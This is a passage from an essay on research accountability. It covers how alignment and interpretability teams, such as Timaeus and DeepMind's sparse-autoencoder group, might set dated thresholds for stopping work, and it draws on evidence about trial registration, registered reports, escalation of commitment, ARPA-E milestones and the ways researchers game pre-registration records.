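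The charitable reading seems stronger on the definition, because the mathematical meaning was already in the 2023 text, but the critical reading seems stronger on the test. Timaeus concluded that it had "validated the basic premises" of the agenda, but without a number for "enough", nobody can say what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. If Timaeus had set a threshold, such as 4 of 10 known structures, it could have reported one score for fast transitions alone and another that included slow ones. Readers could then have seen whether the change of name affected the conclusion.

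The work grew quickly afterwards. In a February 2025 review, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, "as we hypothesized" in the original post, and that it had applied its measurements to models with billions of parameters. It acknowledged that these results did not show the methods would work on the largest models or make AI safer. Its budget had risen from $145,000 at its founding in 2023 to about $2.5 million for 2025.

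By October 2025, the focus on development had loosened. In *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus treated "phase transition" and "developmental stage" as two names for the same thing. He explained that the group had begun with development partly because the learning coefficient is a single number, so tracking it through training gave them more information. With better tools, they could also study networks without following them through training. A reviewer of the original post had argued for a broader view, since singular learning theory might explain how networks handle new data whether or not phase transitions matter. If so, the agenda could have failed on all four counts and still produced something valuable, which is a good argument against a threshold that would have ended the whole programme.

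*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the older description of developmental interpretability, as an attempt to understand training as a sequence of phase transitions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count it among six current orientations in the field.

A test by outsiders in November 2026 gave mixed results. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a billion-parameter model learned to match brackets. Across 154 training snapshots, they measured how tightly the predictions constrained the parameters of each of the model's 144 components, and how much removing that component's output changed the predictions. Changes in the two measures had a typical correlation of 0.51, but largely because of a trend shared across the whole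 model.

This supports the link between geometry and function that the agenda relies on, but it is weaker evidence on whether the geometry can pick out a particular structure as it forms. The model also learned to match brackets only partially and gradually. If learning like this were common, it would fit the description "too infrequent", but one skill in one model can't show that it is common. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating the learning coefficient. At this scale, the usual settings moved the model's weights by several times their size and changed its predictions, so the estimates may not describe the trained model. That casts some doubt on the 2025 claim that the method had scaled successfully.

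The leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute founded a larger organisation, Resolution, in June 2026. They described its work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". A month later, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explained that $52 million of the grant depended on hiring and the need for computing power. Those conditions concern the organisation's growth, and neither is a research result that would end a bet. The grant is also weak evidence about the 2023 agenda, because it pays for many other kinds of research.

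### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Timaeus continued after its check, whereas Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes.

Smith and colleagues started from the hypothesis that if autoencoders would ever be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a measurable task that other people cared about and that might suit autoencoders, and chose detecting harmful intent. They expected that a probe using only a few interpretable features would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

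The probes were trained on 4,046 requests. The hardest test used 3,850 others, with harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

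The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. These scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activity for familiar requests and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. Probes with several features also performed worse on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good autoencoders.

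Even so, the team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also relied on other groups' work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had tested probes on 113 datasets. With plenty of balanced training data, a researcher given autoencoder probes as an extra option would have picked them for 14 datasets and done slightly worse overall than without them. Other researchers had found that autoencoders did badly at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them.

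Several weak results can together justify a decision that none of them could justify alone. Suppose a team gives autoencoders a 50% chance of transforming interpretability, and each negative result is twice as likely if they won't as if they will. One negative result lowers the chance to 33%, and four independent ones lower it to 6%. The actual results weren't fully independent, though. Two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote the study with 113 datasets, and both projects used the same family of autoencoders on versions of the same model.

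Critics objected that the task was badly chosen, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect autoencoder would give a poor probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, which is not really a question about autoencoders. Smith and colleagues conceded much of this and wrote that they were now less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. They also admitted that the comparison was slightly unfair. They had used autoencoders to discover that only the harmless training requests contained questions, and cleaning the data in response probably helped the linear probes too.

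The objection to the task is reasonable, but it came after the result. The team had planned to treat a win for autoencoders as a sign that they deserved more work, so it had to give a loss some weight too. Doubts about the task justify a smaller update. The team answered that, whatever the explanation, autoencoders had failed at something people wanted to do.

A dated threshold could have helped Nanda's team mainly by making it compare autoencoders with simpler methods sooner. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda, who leads the team, says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a small number of features. Suppose that in January 2024 the team had written: "If by 30 June an autoencoder has not beaten a linear probe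 on at least one of three practical tasks, we will move half the team to other work." It would have had to run the comparison about nine months before it published one. By then, Casper had also been asking for comparisons with simpler methods.

But the team might have chosen a threshold based on reconstruction, which would have been a natural choice in 2024. Autoencoders would probably have passed, because new designs kept improving on that measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a pass could have been. The researchers trained four leading designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

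Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose important parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to random. On real language models, the partly random versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability of features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. A threshold on any of these scores would have been one of Teller's pedestals, since an autoencoder could pass it without finding the right features.

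A threshold on practical tasks could also have been too harsh. Nanda now thinks autoencoders are good at suggesting new explanations, but worse than simple methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. If all three tasks had involved known targets, the team would have stopped without learning whether autoencoders could suggest new explanations. This is a good reason for a threshold that reassigns some of the staff instead of ending the work. The team did something similar in 2025 by keeping autoencoders as one of several tools.

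The team's conditions for returning to the subject were vaguer than its reasons for leaving. It could imagine coming back if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if there was "significant progress" on the core problems. Autoencoder researchers who wanted to show such progress would not know what to aim for.

### Two-week limits

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a time limit that the DeepMind team later adopted. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no "signs of life". Researchers can explore freely during that time, but at the end they should show that their findings help with some objective task, preferably after discussing them with someone outside the project. If they can't, they may extend the deadline once, by a fixed amount.

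Short time limits make sense when there are many ideas to try and most of them are bad. Suppose 5% of ideas are workable, and a workable idea shows promising results within two weeks half the time and within six weeks 80% of the time. A researcher who gives each idea two weeks can try 26 a year and will find 0.65 workable ones on average, compared with 0.35 if each idea gets six weeks. The researcher abandons half of the workable ideas they try under the two-week limit, but still finds nearly twice as many. However, if only 5% of workable ideas show promising results within two weeks, a researcher using that limit will find one about every 15 years.

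The team accepts that short time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It allows longer periods where experiments are slow, as when designing new kinds of network. It also distinguishes a problem from an approach to it, so after two failed weeks a researcher can try another approach to the same problem. This resembles Lakatos's distinction between a research programme's core and the assumptions around it. The team praises a group at Anthropic that follows its curiosity more freely and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check, but suspects that most researchers would do worse without limits.

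The two-week rule sets a clear deadline but a weak requirement for what the project must have achieved by then. Researchers may choose the objective task after seeing what they found, so they can look for one that suits their findings. The team also offers a softer version, in which the two weeks end with a check-in and researchers may continue if they still have ideas. Researchers who enjoy a project nearly always have more ideas, so under that version it is mostly up to the person outside the project to stop it.

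## Evidence from medicine, social science and management

Project time limits and written predictions help only if people obey the limits and the predictions affect what they report afterwards. Alignment research has too short a history to show whether either happens, but people in medicine, psychology, economics and management have tried similar methods. In those fields, detailed advance records seem to make published results less flattering. The evidence that advance thresholds make people stop sooner is weaker, and in one pair of experiments a threshold made people more likely to continue.

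### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers running a medical trial usually measure many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. They are supposed to judge whether the treatment works by one of these, called the primary outcome. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure makes the treatment look best. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers have to name their primary outcome.

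*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
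| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those 12 included neither of the two trials that succeeded on the primary outcome, then 14 trials, or 56%, could have announced a success under the old rules, almost exactly the earlier rate. Some of those benefits were probably flukes. If a trial of a useless drug has 20 independent secondary measures, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a false benefit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

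All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some of the alternative explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so the later treatments were not obviously tested against stronger alternatives. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because most large trials funded by the institute were published. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change.

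The trials also changed in what they measured. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 14 of the earlier trials and 21 of the later ones had a primary outcome such as death, stroke or heart attack. The rest used an indicator such as blood pressure or artery width, which is often easier to improve. The change in outcomes doesn't explain the drop, because 7 of the 14 earlier trials with serious outcomes showed a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

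Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration can't have shaped the original plans for these trials, though it might still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes when the results came in.

Null results have remained common since registration became normal. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals. The share that found no significant effect on the primary outcome rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. The first group had only five trials, so the rise may be chance, and this share can change for reasons unrelated to registration.

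### Registered reports in psychology

A registered report goes further than registration, because a journal accepts the plan before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports in psychology they could find as of November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

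Researchers who choose this format may be more careful than those who don't, or they may use it to check a published claim that they already doubt. Journals may also prefer plans whose result is hard to guess, since reviewers have to find the study worthwhile whichever way it turns out. Any of these would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect on honesty.

Some arithmetic shows how much such differences could explain. If a fraction t of the hypotheses are true, a study detects a true one with probability w (its statistical power), and 5% of false ones appear true by chance, the share of positive results should be

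t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05

With a power of 90%, a 44% success rate implies that about 46% of the hypotheses in the registered reports were true. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, honest reporting would have produced a success rate of only 90%, not 96%. Differences between the hypotheses could in principle account for most of the gap, but only if almost all the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were true.

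Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Suppose that 46% of hypotheses are true in ordinary papers too. If researchers reached a 96% rate of positive results by leaving failed studies unpublished, about 94% of those results would still be correct. If they reached it by adjusting their analyses until something worked, at most 48% would be. The second practice is therefore much more worrying for a reader checking whether a particular finding is true. A funder scoring a team's track record should worry about both, because hiding failures also makes a team look more successful than it is.

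### Plans with and without detail

Economists have evidence on how detailed a record needs to be. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. An unusual number of results just past the conventional cutoff for significance is one such sign, because honest research gives no reason to expect it.

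Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the results of preregistered trials and other trials published from 2018 to 2021. But preregistered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Many economists had either filed no such plan or written a preregistration too vague to limit what they could do once they had data, much like the vague version of the invented detector record.

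This comparison has the same selection problem as the one in psychology. Journals did not assign plans at random, and researchers who write complete plans might not have p-hacked anyway. Still, the finding about preregistration alone is hard to explain by selection. If careful researchers are more likely to preregister, preregistered studies should have looked better even if preregistration had no effect, but they did not look better.

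### Why people continue with failing projects

Stopping is a different problem from reporting, because a researcher can report a bad result honestly and still ask for another six months. In the classic experiment, from 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice president. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. The students then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

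In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen which division to fund, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups averaged between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Giving more money to a struggling division can be sensible, but that reasoning applied equally to students who inherited the same bad result, and they gave much less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put in more money to avoid admitting that their first choice was wrong. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

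FORRT's catalogue entry for the experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results, so the exact effect may not be reliable. However, other studies have found similar results. In a dissertation on managers' reviews of failing new products, Schmidt (1996) found that people were generally more committed when they were personally responsible and when the product was more innovative. The second finding is a bad sign for research groups because nearly all their projects are new.

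### Whether thresholds help

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news. Three worked best: setting a minimum target in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they made their decisions rather than by the results, as a funder does when it judges a bet ex ante. FORRT's entry on deescalation strategies lists a failed replication from 2021, but that study tested holding people accountable for their process or their results. The entry lists no replication of the minimum-target finding, successful or failed.

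Later experiments gave conflicting results on who should choose the target. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who were managing a failing product launch. Giving the executives better information did little, as did asking them to commit at launch to a rule of their own. Giving them a predetermined rule worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still. No remedy completely removed the bias toward continuing.

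Cheng, Schulz and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment*, found the reverse. A hurdle rate is the minimum return a project must offer to be funded. Managers who set their own hurdle rates escalated less, while rates set by the organisation had no clear effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The managers' own rates were higher than the average return on the investments they already held. Perhaps these rates worked because they were strict, and would have worked as well if someone else had set them. The two experiments also involved different decisions, so they don't settle who should set a research team's threshold.

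A threshold can also backfire. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) gave MBA students a case about a company that makes car valves, whose new product had fallen well short of its original forecast. Half of the students also learned that the product had narrowly missed the minimum market share it needed. The minimum was 25% in the first experiment, where the product had 23.75%, and 10% in the second, where it had 9.5%. The table shows how many students chose to continue.

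| Students' role | First experiment: threshold | First experiment: no threshold | Second experiment: threshold | Second experiment: no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had launched the product | 77% | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| Took over from someone else | 69% | 36% | 56% | 25% |
| All students | 73% | 51% | 60% | 43% |

In both experiments, most students who had a threshold continued after missing it, and students with a threshold were more likely to continue than students without one. The overall difference was statistically significant in the first experiment but only marginally so in the second. Liang's explanation is that the threshold gave students a second, easier goal, so they compared 23.75% with 25% instead of with the original forecast and felt close to the goal. The effect was largest among students who took over from someone else, so a near miss cancelled much of the benefit of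 bringing in a new decision-maker.

These were classroom exercises with modest samples. The figures for the second experiment fit a total of 94 students, but the sample description implies 121. Liang did not test larger misses, and still recommends stopping rules. But near misses will be common in research. If the invented detector leads the probe by 3.8 points in March, its team will be tempted to treat the 4-point threshold as almost met, and could reasonably argue that the measurement is only accurate to about 3 points. The team should decide in December either that 3.8 means stop or that an outsider will make the decision.

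Reviews can also end projects too soon. In the experiment in *Post Investment Reviews*, managers saw information showing that a project would be profitable from that point on. They were less likely to continue it when the review emphasised that past returns had fallen short of the original projections. A funder who opens a review by reading out a team's failed predictions could make the same mistake.

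### Milestones at ARPA-E

The best field evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency modelled on DARPA that funds risky energy research. Its projects must by law have "go/no-go" milestones, and the agency's program directors can change or end a project that misses them. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied the agency's internal data to see how program directors used this power. An earlier version of the analysis appears in the National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment of the agency.

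ARPA-E program directors meet each team every quarter and rate its project green, yellow or red. Red means that the project has missed important milestones and may not recover. The agency still gives quarterly ratings, and in slides for a 2024 kickoff meeting it told a group of teams that its view would not always match their own (ARPA-E, 2024).

Of 440 completed projects, ARPA-E ended 25 early, or about 6%. 22 of those 25 had a red rating in their last quarter. But a red rating rarely led to early termination. About 39% of all the projects, or roughly 170, had at least one red quarter. Even if all 25 cancelled projects were among them, around 85% of the projects with a red quarter were not ended early.

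This could mean that program directors were too lenient, but there are other explanations. After a red quarter, a project had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. The National Academies argue that a fixed rule, such as cancelling any project after two red quarters, could end one whose lead researcher had simply been ill. Directors also had milder options than cancellation. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors often changed budgets and especially timelines, and that these changes depended more on poor performance than on strong performance. On average, though, projects were extended by half a year and their budgets grew by $0.2 million.

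Projects that ARPA-E shortened or cut produced fewer early outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Directors may have correctly picked out the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may also have disrupted the work. Nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have achieved, and ARPA-E has no control group of similar projects that it managed without milestones.

ARPA-E's records are also less useful for judging projects in hindsight than they first appear. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. When a team missed a target, the director might lower, postpone or drop it, and when a team met its targets easily, the director might make later ones harder. Either response can be good management. However, the database did not reliably show when someone had altered an existing milestone, and ARPA-E kept no systematic record of why milestones changed,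 so a later reviewer could not tell justified changes from unjustified ones.

In an experiment inside a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for having different people start and review a project. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed program director at least once, mostly because directors serve three-year terms. Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between a change of director and early termination after controlling for the projects' size, planned length and type of organisation. With only 25 terminations, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

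### The popular advice about kill criteria

The experiments on minimum targets and hurdle rates come closest to testing kill criteria, but they do not test Annie Duke and Astro Teller's advice. Duke advises people to choose both a state and a date for themselves. The experiments' results are mixed on whether self-chosen rules help, and none shows whether adding a date makes a difference.

Duke's "quitting coach" resembles the new decision-maker who did well in the experiment with executives, but a coach can only advise, while the new decision-maker could stop the project. None of these experiments tested Teller's advice to attempt the hardest part first, because none varied the order of the work. Teller's evidence for it is a handful of stories from X, selected by X itself.

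Data from ordinary companies may be scarce because few use such rules. According to Liang, a 2014 study of new product development by Sarangee and colleagues found no teams that reported using stopping rules to prevent escalation. The advice to use them may well be sound, but it rests on its logic and on indirect evidence.

### Small, exploratory alignment projects

These studies measured what researchers published and when people stopped. None tested whether a record helps a later judge tell a sound bet from an excuse. Their findings also apply unevenly to a project with two researchers, six months and no single decisive experiment.

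The heart trials are most useful as a warning about choosing among outcomes. An alignment team can have just as many measures to choose from, but naming a primary outcome constrains it less because its experiments are so easy to repeat. If its detector fails, the team can quietly start a second study, name a new outcome and report only the second study. The record has to cover every attempt, including abandoned ones, to give the protection a registry gives in medicine.

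Registered reports are harder to copy. Waiting for a journal to review a plan could use up much of a six-month project, and reviewers can't approve experiments that the team hasn't thought of yet. A funder could copy one part of the format, the promise to accept a negative result, by paying for a public write-up whatever the team finds. Fewer failures would then go unpublished, but this would not reduce p-hacking.

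The lesson from economics about detail probably carries over best, because it depends on how people behave when a plan is vague, which isn't specific to economics. A team doing exploratory work can't write an analysis plan for the whole project in December, but it can write a short one before each test, as the researcher who studied small networks did when the idea of carry-through came up mid-project.

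A plan for one test has limited value when the decision depends on many tests, as it did when Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. A team could instead write down beforehand how much each likely result would change its estimate of the chance of success. For example, it might record that losing to a linear probe would lower its estimate from 50% to 35%, and that failing at steering as well would lower it to 20%. A reviewer could later check whether the team had lowered its estimate as much as it said it would.

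The experiments on stopping apply less directly to alignment research. Their participants read a short case with one clear number, such as a market share, and made one decision. Researchers usually have several unclear results and a plausible story about each, which probably makes self-justification easier. Fixed thresholds are also harder to write for such projects, which strengthens the case for an outside decision-maker, who can weigh mixed evidence without a formula. The expense is harder to justify for small projects, however. ARPA-E's average award was $2.3 million, which can justify an expert's time every quarter, but a project with a $60,000 computing budget may justify only one review, halfway through.

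There is also a theoretical reason not to use strict stopping rules in exploratory work. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, who argues that short-term rewards and strict termination suit work that improves known methods, while exploring new ones requires long time horizons and tolerance of early failure. The detector project mostly improves a known method, so a firm threshold in March suits it. A project to find out what kinds of structure form inside a network during training is closer to exploration. Its funder might do better to guarantee a year of support and set a threshold for expanding the project, so that a poor early result limits the next grant without ending the current one.

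## How records are gamed

Once funders reward well-kept records, teams have a reason to write records that will look good whatever happens. Klonsky (2024), in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, argues that this is already happening in psychology. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they distort both the indicator and the activity it is meant to measure, as when schools neglect science and writing to prepare children for standardised tests. Hundreds of journals now award badges to preregistered papers. Klonsky thinks preregistration is a good tool but expects researchers to pursue the badge instead.

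A record that names the cause of a failure is good evidence that a team is sound only because sound teams write such records more often than unsound teams do. If these records help teams win grants, unsound teams will learn to write them too, and the records will become weaker evidence.

### Two audiences

A team that believes its project has a 30% chance of success gains by writing 60% in its application, because the funder is then more likely to pay. If the project fails, the team would rather have written 10%, so that it could tell the funder the project was a known long shot.

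The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, penalises both exaggerations. The table shows the scores for a team whose true chance is 30%.

| Reported chance | Score after success | Score after failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Reporting 60% instead of an honest 30% worsens the expected score by 0.09, the square of the 0.30 exaggeration. Few teams would give up a grant to avoid that. Suppose the invented detector project costs $180,000 and the exaggeration turns a rejection into an award. To cancel the gain, the funder would have to cut the team's later grants by $20,000 for every 0.01 on its score. No funder would do this, because an honest team that reported 30% would lose $800,000 more if it succeeded, with a score of 0.49, than if it failed, with a score of 0.09.

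A funder can compare a team's forecasts with its results over several projects. If the team's 60% forecasts come true 30% of the time, the funder can treat its next 60% forecast as 30%. The funder can also ask for the probability twice, once in the application and again after the award, when the team has more reason to give a low number. If the team writes 60% in March and 15% in April, with no new evidence, neither number is reliable.

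### Wording too vague to fail

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the example of a plan to "exclude participants who are distracted". The researchers could decide what counts as distracted after seeing which definition helps them. A plan to exclude anyone who gets at least two of three comprehension checks wrong leaves no such choice. An alignment team has the same freedom as those researchers if it plans to discard a model's "incoherent" answers without defining the term.

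A vague plan can look better than a precise one when someone checks whether the study followed it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared preregistered psychology studies with their plans and recorded no departure when the plan was too vague to tell, which they acknowledge favoured vague plans. They also cite a review of gambling studies by Heirene and colleagues, in which the reviewers lacked the information to settle 40.6% of their ratings. Timaeus had the same problem when it renamed its phase transitions "developmental stages", because it had never said how many transitions would be enough.

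Before the work starts, a funder can check the record for vague wording by giving it to two outsiders with a few invented results and asking each which results would count as a pass. If they disagree, the team should rewrite the record.

### Thresholds that are easy to pass

A threshold can be precise and still be almost certain to be met. Suppose the invented team saw its detector beat the linear probe by 6 points in an unreported November trial. It can then set a threshold of 4 points for March and look disciplined when the detector passes.

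A funder can guard against this by asking the team for its probability of passing. The invented team gave itself a 50% chance of passing in March, so a pass would raise its chance of success from 30% to 60%. If it had given itself a 95% chance of passing, a pass would raise its chance of success only to about 32% (0.30 / 0.95), and the funder would learn almost nothing from the test. A team could lie and write 50%, but it would then pass too often over several tests. A team that really had a 50% chance each time would pass five independent tests in a row only about 3% of the time.

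Teams can also put their thresholds on the easy parts of a project, as Teller's pedestal builders do. A sign of this is that the hardest step is scheduled after the team's last chance to stop. To correct it, the team can write down the project's most likely cause of failure, then check that an early test would reveal it.

### Foreseeing everything

A team that lists twenty risks can claim afterwards to have foreseen almost any failure. Such a list is usually unranked and includes no plan for dealing with any of the risks.

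A funder can ask the team to divide 100 points among the possible causes of failure, according to how likely each is to be the main one, with some points for "something else". A team that lists twenty risks can give each only about 5 points on average. If the labels turn out to be at fault, the team can fairly say it had worried about them if it gave them 40 points, but not if it gave them 2.

### Registering after seeing the results

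Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes a practice he calls PARKing, or preregistering after the results are known. A researcher finishes an experiment, registers a plan that predicts its results, and later publishes the experiment as if it had been run after registration. Yamada thinks that people who would never invent data might do this, because each step is close to normal work and faking data is punished much more severely. He saw no way for journals to detect it. He expected rich laboratories to find it easiest, since a researcher has to pay for experiments that don't work and then discard them.

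Experiments on AI models remove most of that expense. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search until something works and readers will never see the search. At $1 and 30 seconds each, all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. A researcher could then pick three models from different companies that happened to show the effect and present them as a robustness check.

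Trying many prompts first does no harm if the researcher then tests the best one on new data. Suppose a researcher tries 100 useless prompts, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. At least one will almost certainly appear to work (99.4%), but it has only a 5% chance of doing so again on new questions. Repeating the original questions doesn't solve the problem, because the same model and settings may reproduce the lucky result.

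New data don't solve everything, however, because some prompts really do produce anchoring, and will pass a second test, even though most similar prompts don't. Readers therefore need to know how many other prompts failed. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers must report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those results influenced the hypothesis. They must also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about both, but argues that a false statement on record makes deception riskier.

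Horton's price helps with detection. If a team rents its models from a company, the bills show how much the team used them before it registered its plan. A funder could ask for the bills when a result matters enough. A team that runs models on its own computers will have no such bills, though the computers may keep logs.

Publishing the code lets anyone rerun a cheap experiment, and some researchers think that is enough. Vaccaro points out that rerunning the final version doesn't reveal earlier versions, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to look for them.

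### What a date proves

To show that it wrote a record before the results, a team needs a date it could not have changed. The date on a file is nearly worthless as evidence because anyone can change the clock on their computer, as Yamada notes.

A public archive is better because someone other than the researchers records when the document arrived. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains that researchers can keep a plan private on the Open Science Framework for a time, which helps teams that worry about competitors. But an archive is useful only if readers can identify the right document. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude four of 38 plans because they could not tell which version was final.

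A team can also publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. With SHA-256, a common kind, changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. The team posts the hash in December and reveals the document in July, when anybody can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The document should include random characters, because if it contained only a percentage, a reader could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 100.

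Git links its entries with hashes, so changing an old entry changes the identifier of every later one. But a team with the only copy can still rebuild the whole history. Emailing the record to the outside judge is simpler and safer.

All these methods can prove that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the results did not exist already or that the team had not written other documents. Claesen and colleagues recommend that researchers also report when they began to collect data, but readers still have to take that date on trust. In the invented project, the judge could ensure that no results existed beforehand by creating the test data only after receiving the record.

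### Filing many predictions and citing the winners

Suppose that in December a team publishes hashes of 1,024 documents, one for each possible combination of results in ten yes-or-no experiments. In July it reveals only the one with all ten results correct. The date and the hash are genuine, but the team has shown no skill because it covered every possible combination.

In a more ordinary version, which Yamada calls "overissuing", a researcher registers many nearly identical experiments and publishes only the ones that succeed. If each experiment has a 5% chance of a false success, a useless method will probably succeed at least once in twenty experiments. Reviewers who see only the published experiment's registration have no reason to be suspicious.

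Overissuing leaves registrations without results, but so does slow research. Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 92 had led to published papers so far. Many of the other 293 may be unfinished rather than failed. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, suggested that researchers with a null result should at least note it on the registration.

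A funder can ask each team to number its records and report the outcome of every one, including those for abandoned projects. If a team shows only records 3, 8 and 11, the funder knows to ask about the other eight.

### Switching outcomes silently

A team might promise in its record to measure how many deceptive answers its detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the result is poor, the team could report only overall accuracy. A reader who compared the paper with the record would notice the change, but few readers make that comparison.

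Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes that medical trials reported with the outcomes they had registered. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for the last list of outcomes registered before it began, using the registry's history when the team had changed its entry. They counted any openly declared change as correct.

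The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes the teams had planned. They reported 55% of the secondary outcomes and added 365 undeclared new ones, about five per trial. Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) broke the reporting rules the journals had endorsed.

That last figure slightly overstates the problem, because a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to break the rules. At the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 20 of 22 trials broke them, but the papers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes. The figure for primary outcomes is the better guide to how often a trial's main result had changed. A larger review of mostly medical research, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. That estimate includes some disclosed changes and some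 studies registered late.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. *COMPare* quotes one reply that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since researchers may have good reasons to change a plan. That may be true, but the letters objected only to changes that the papers had not mentioned.

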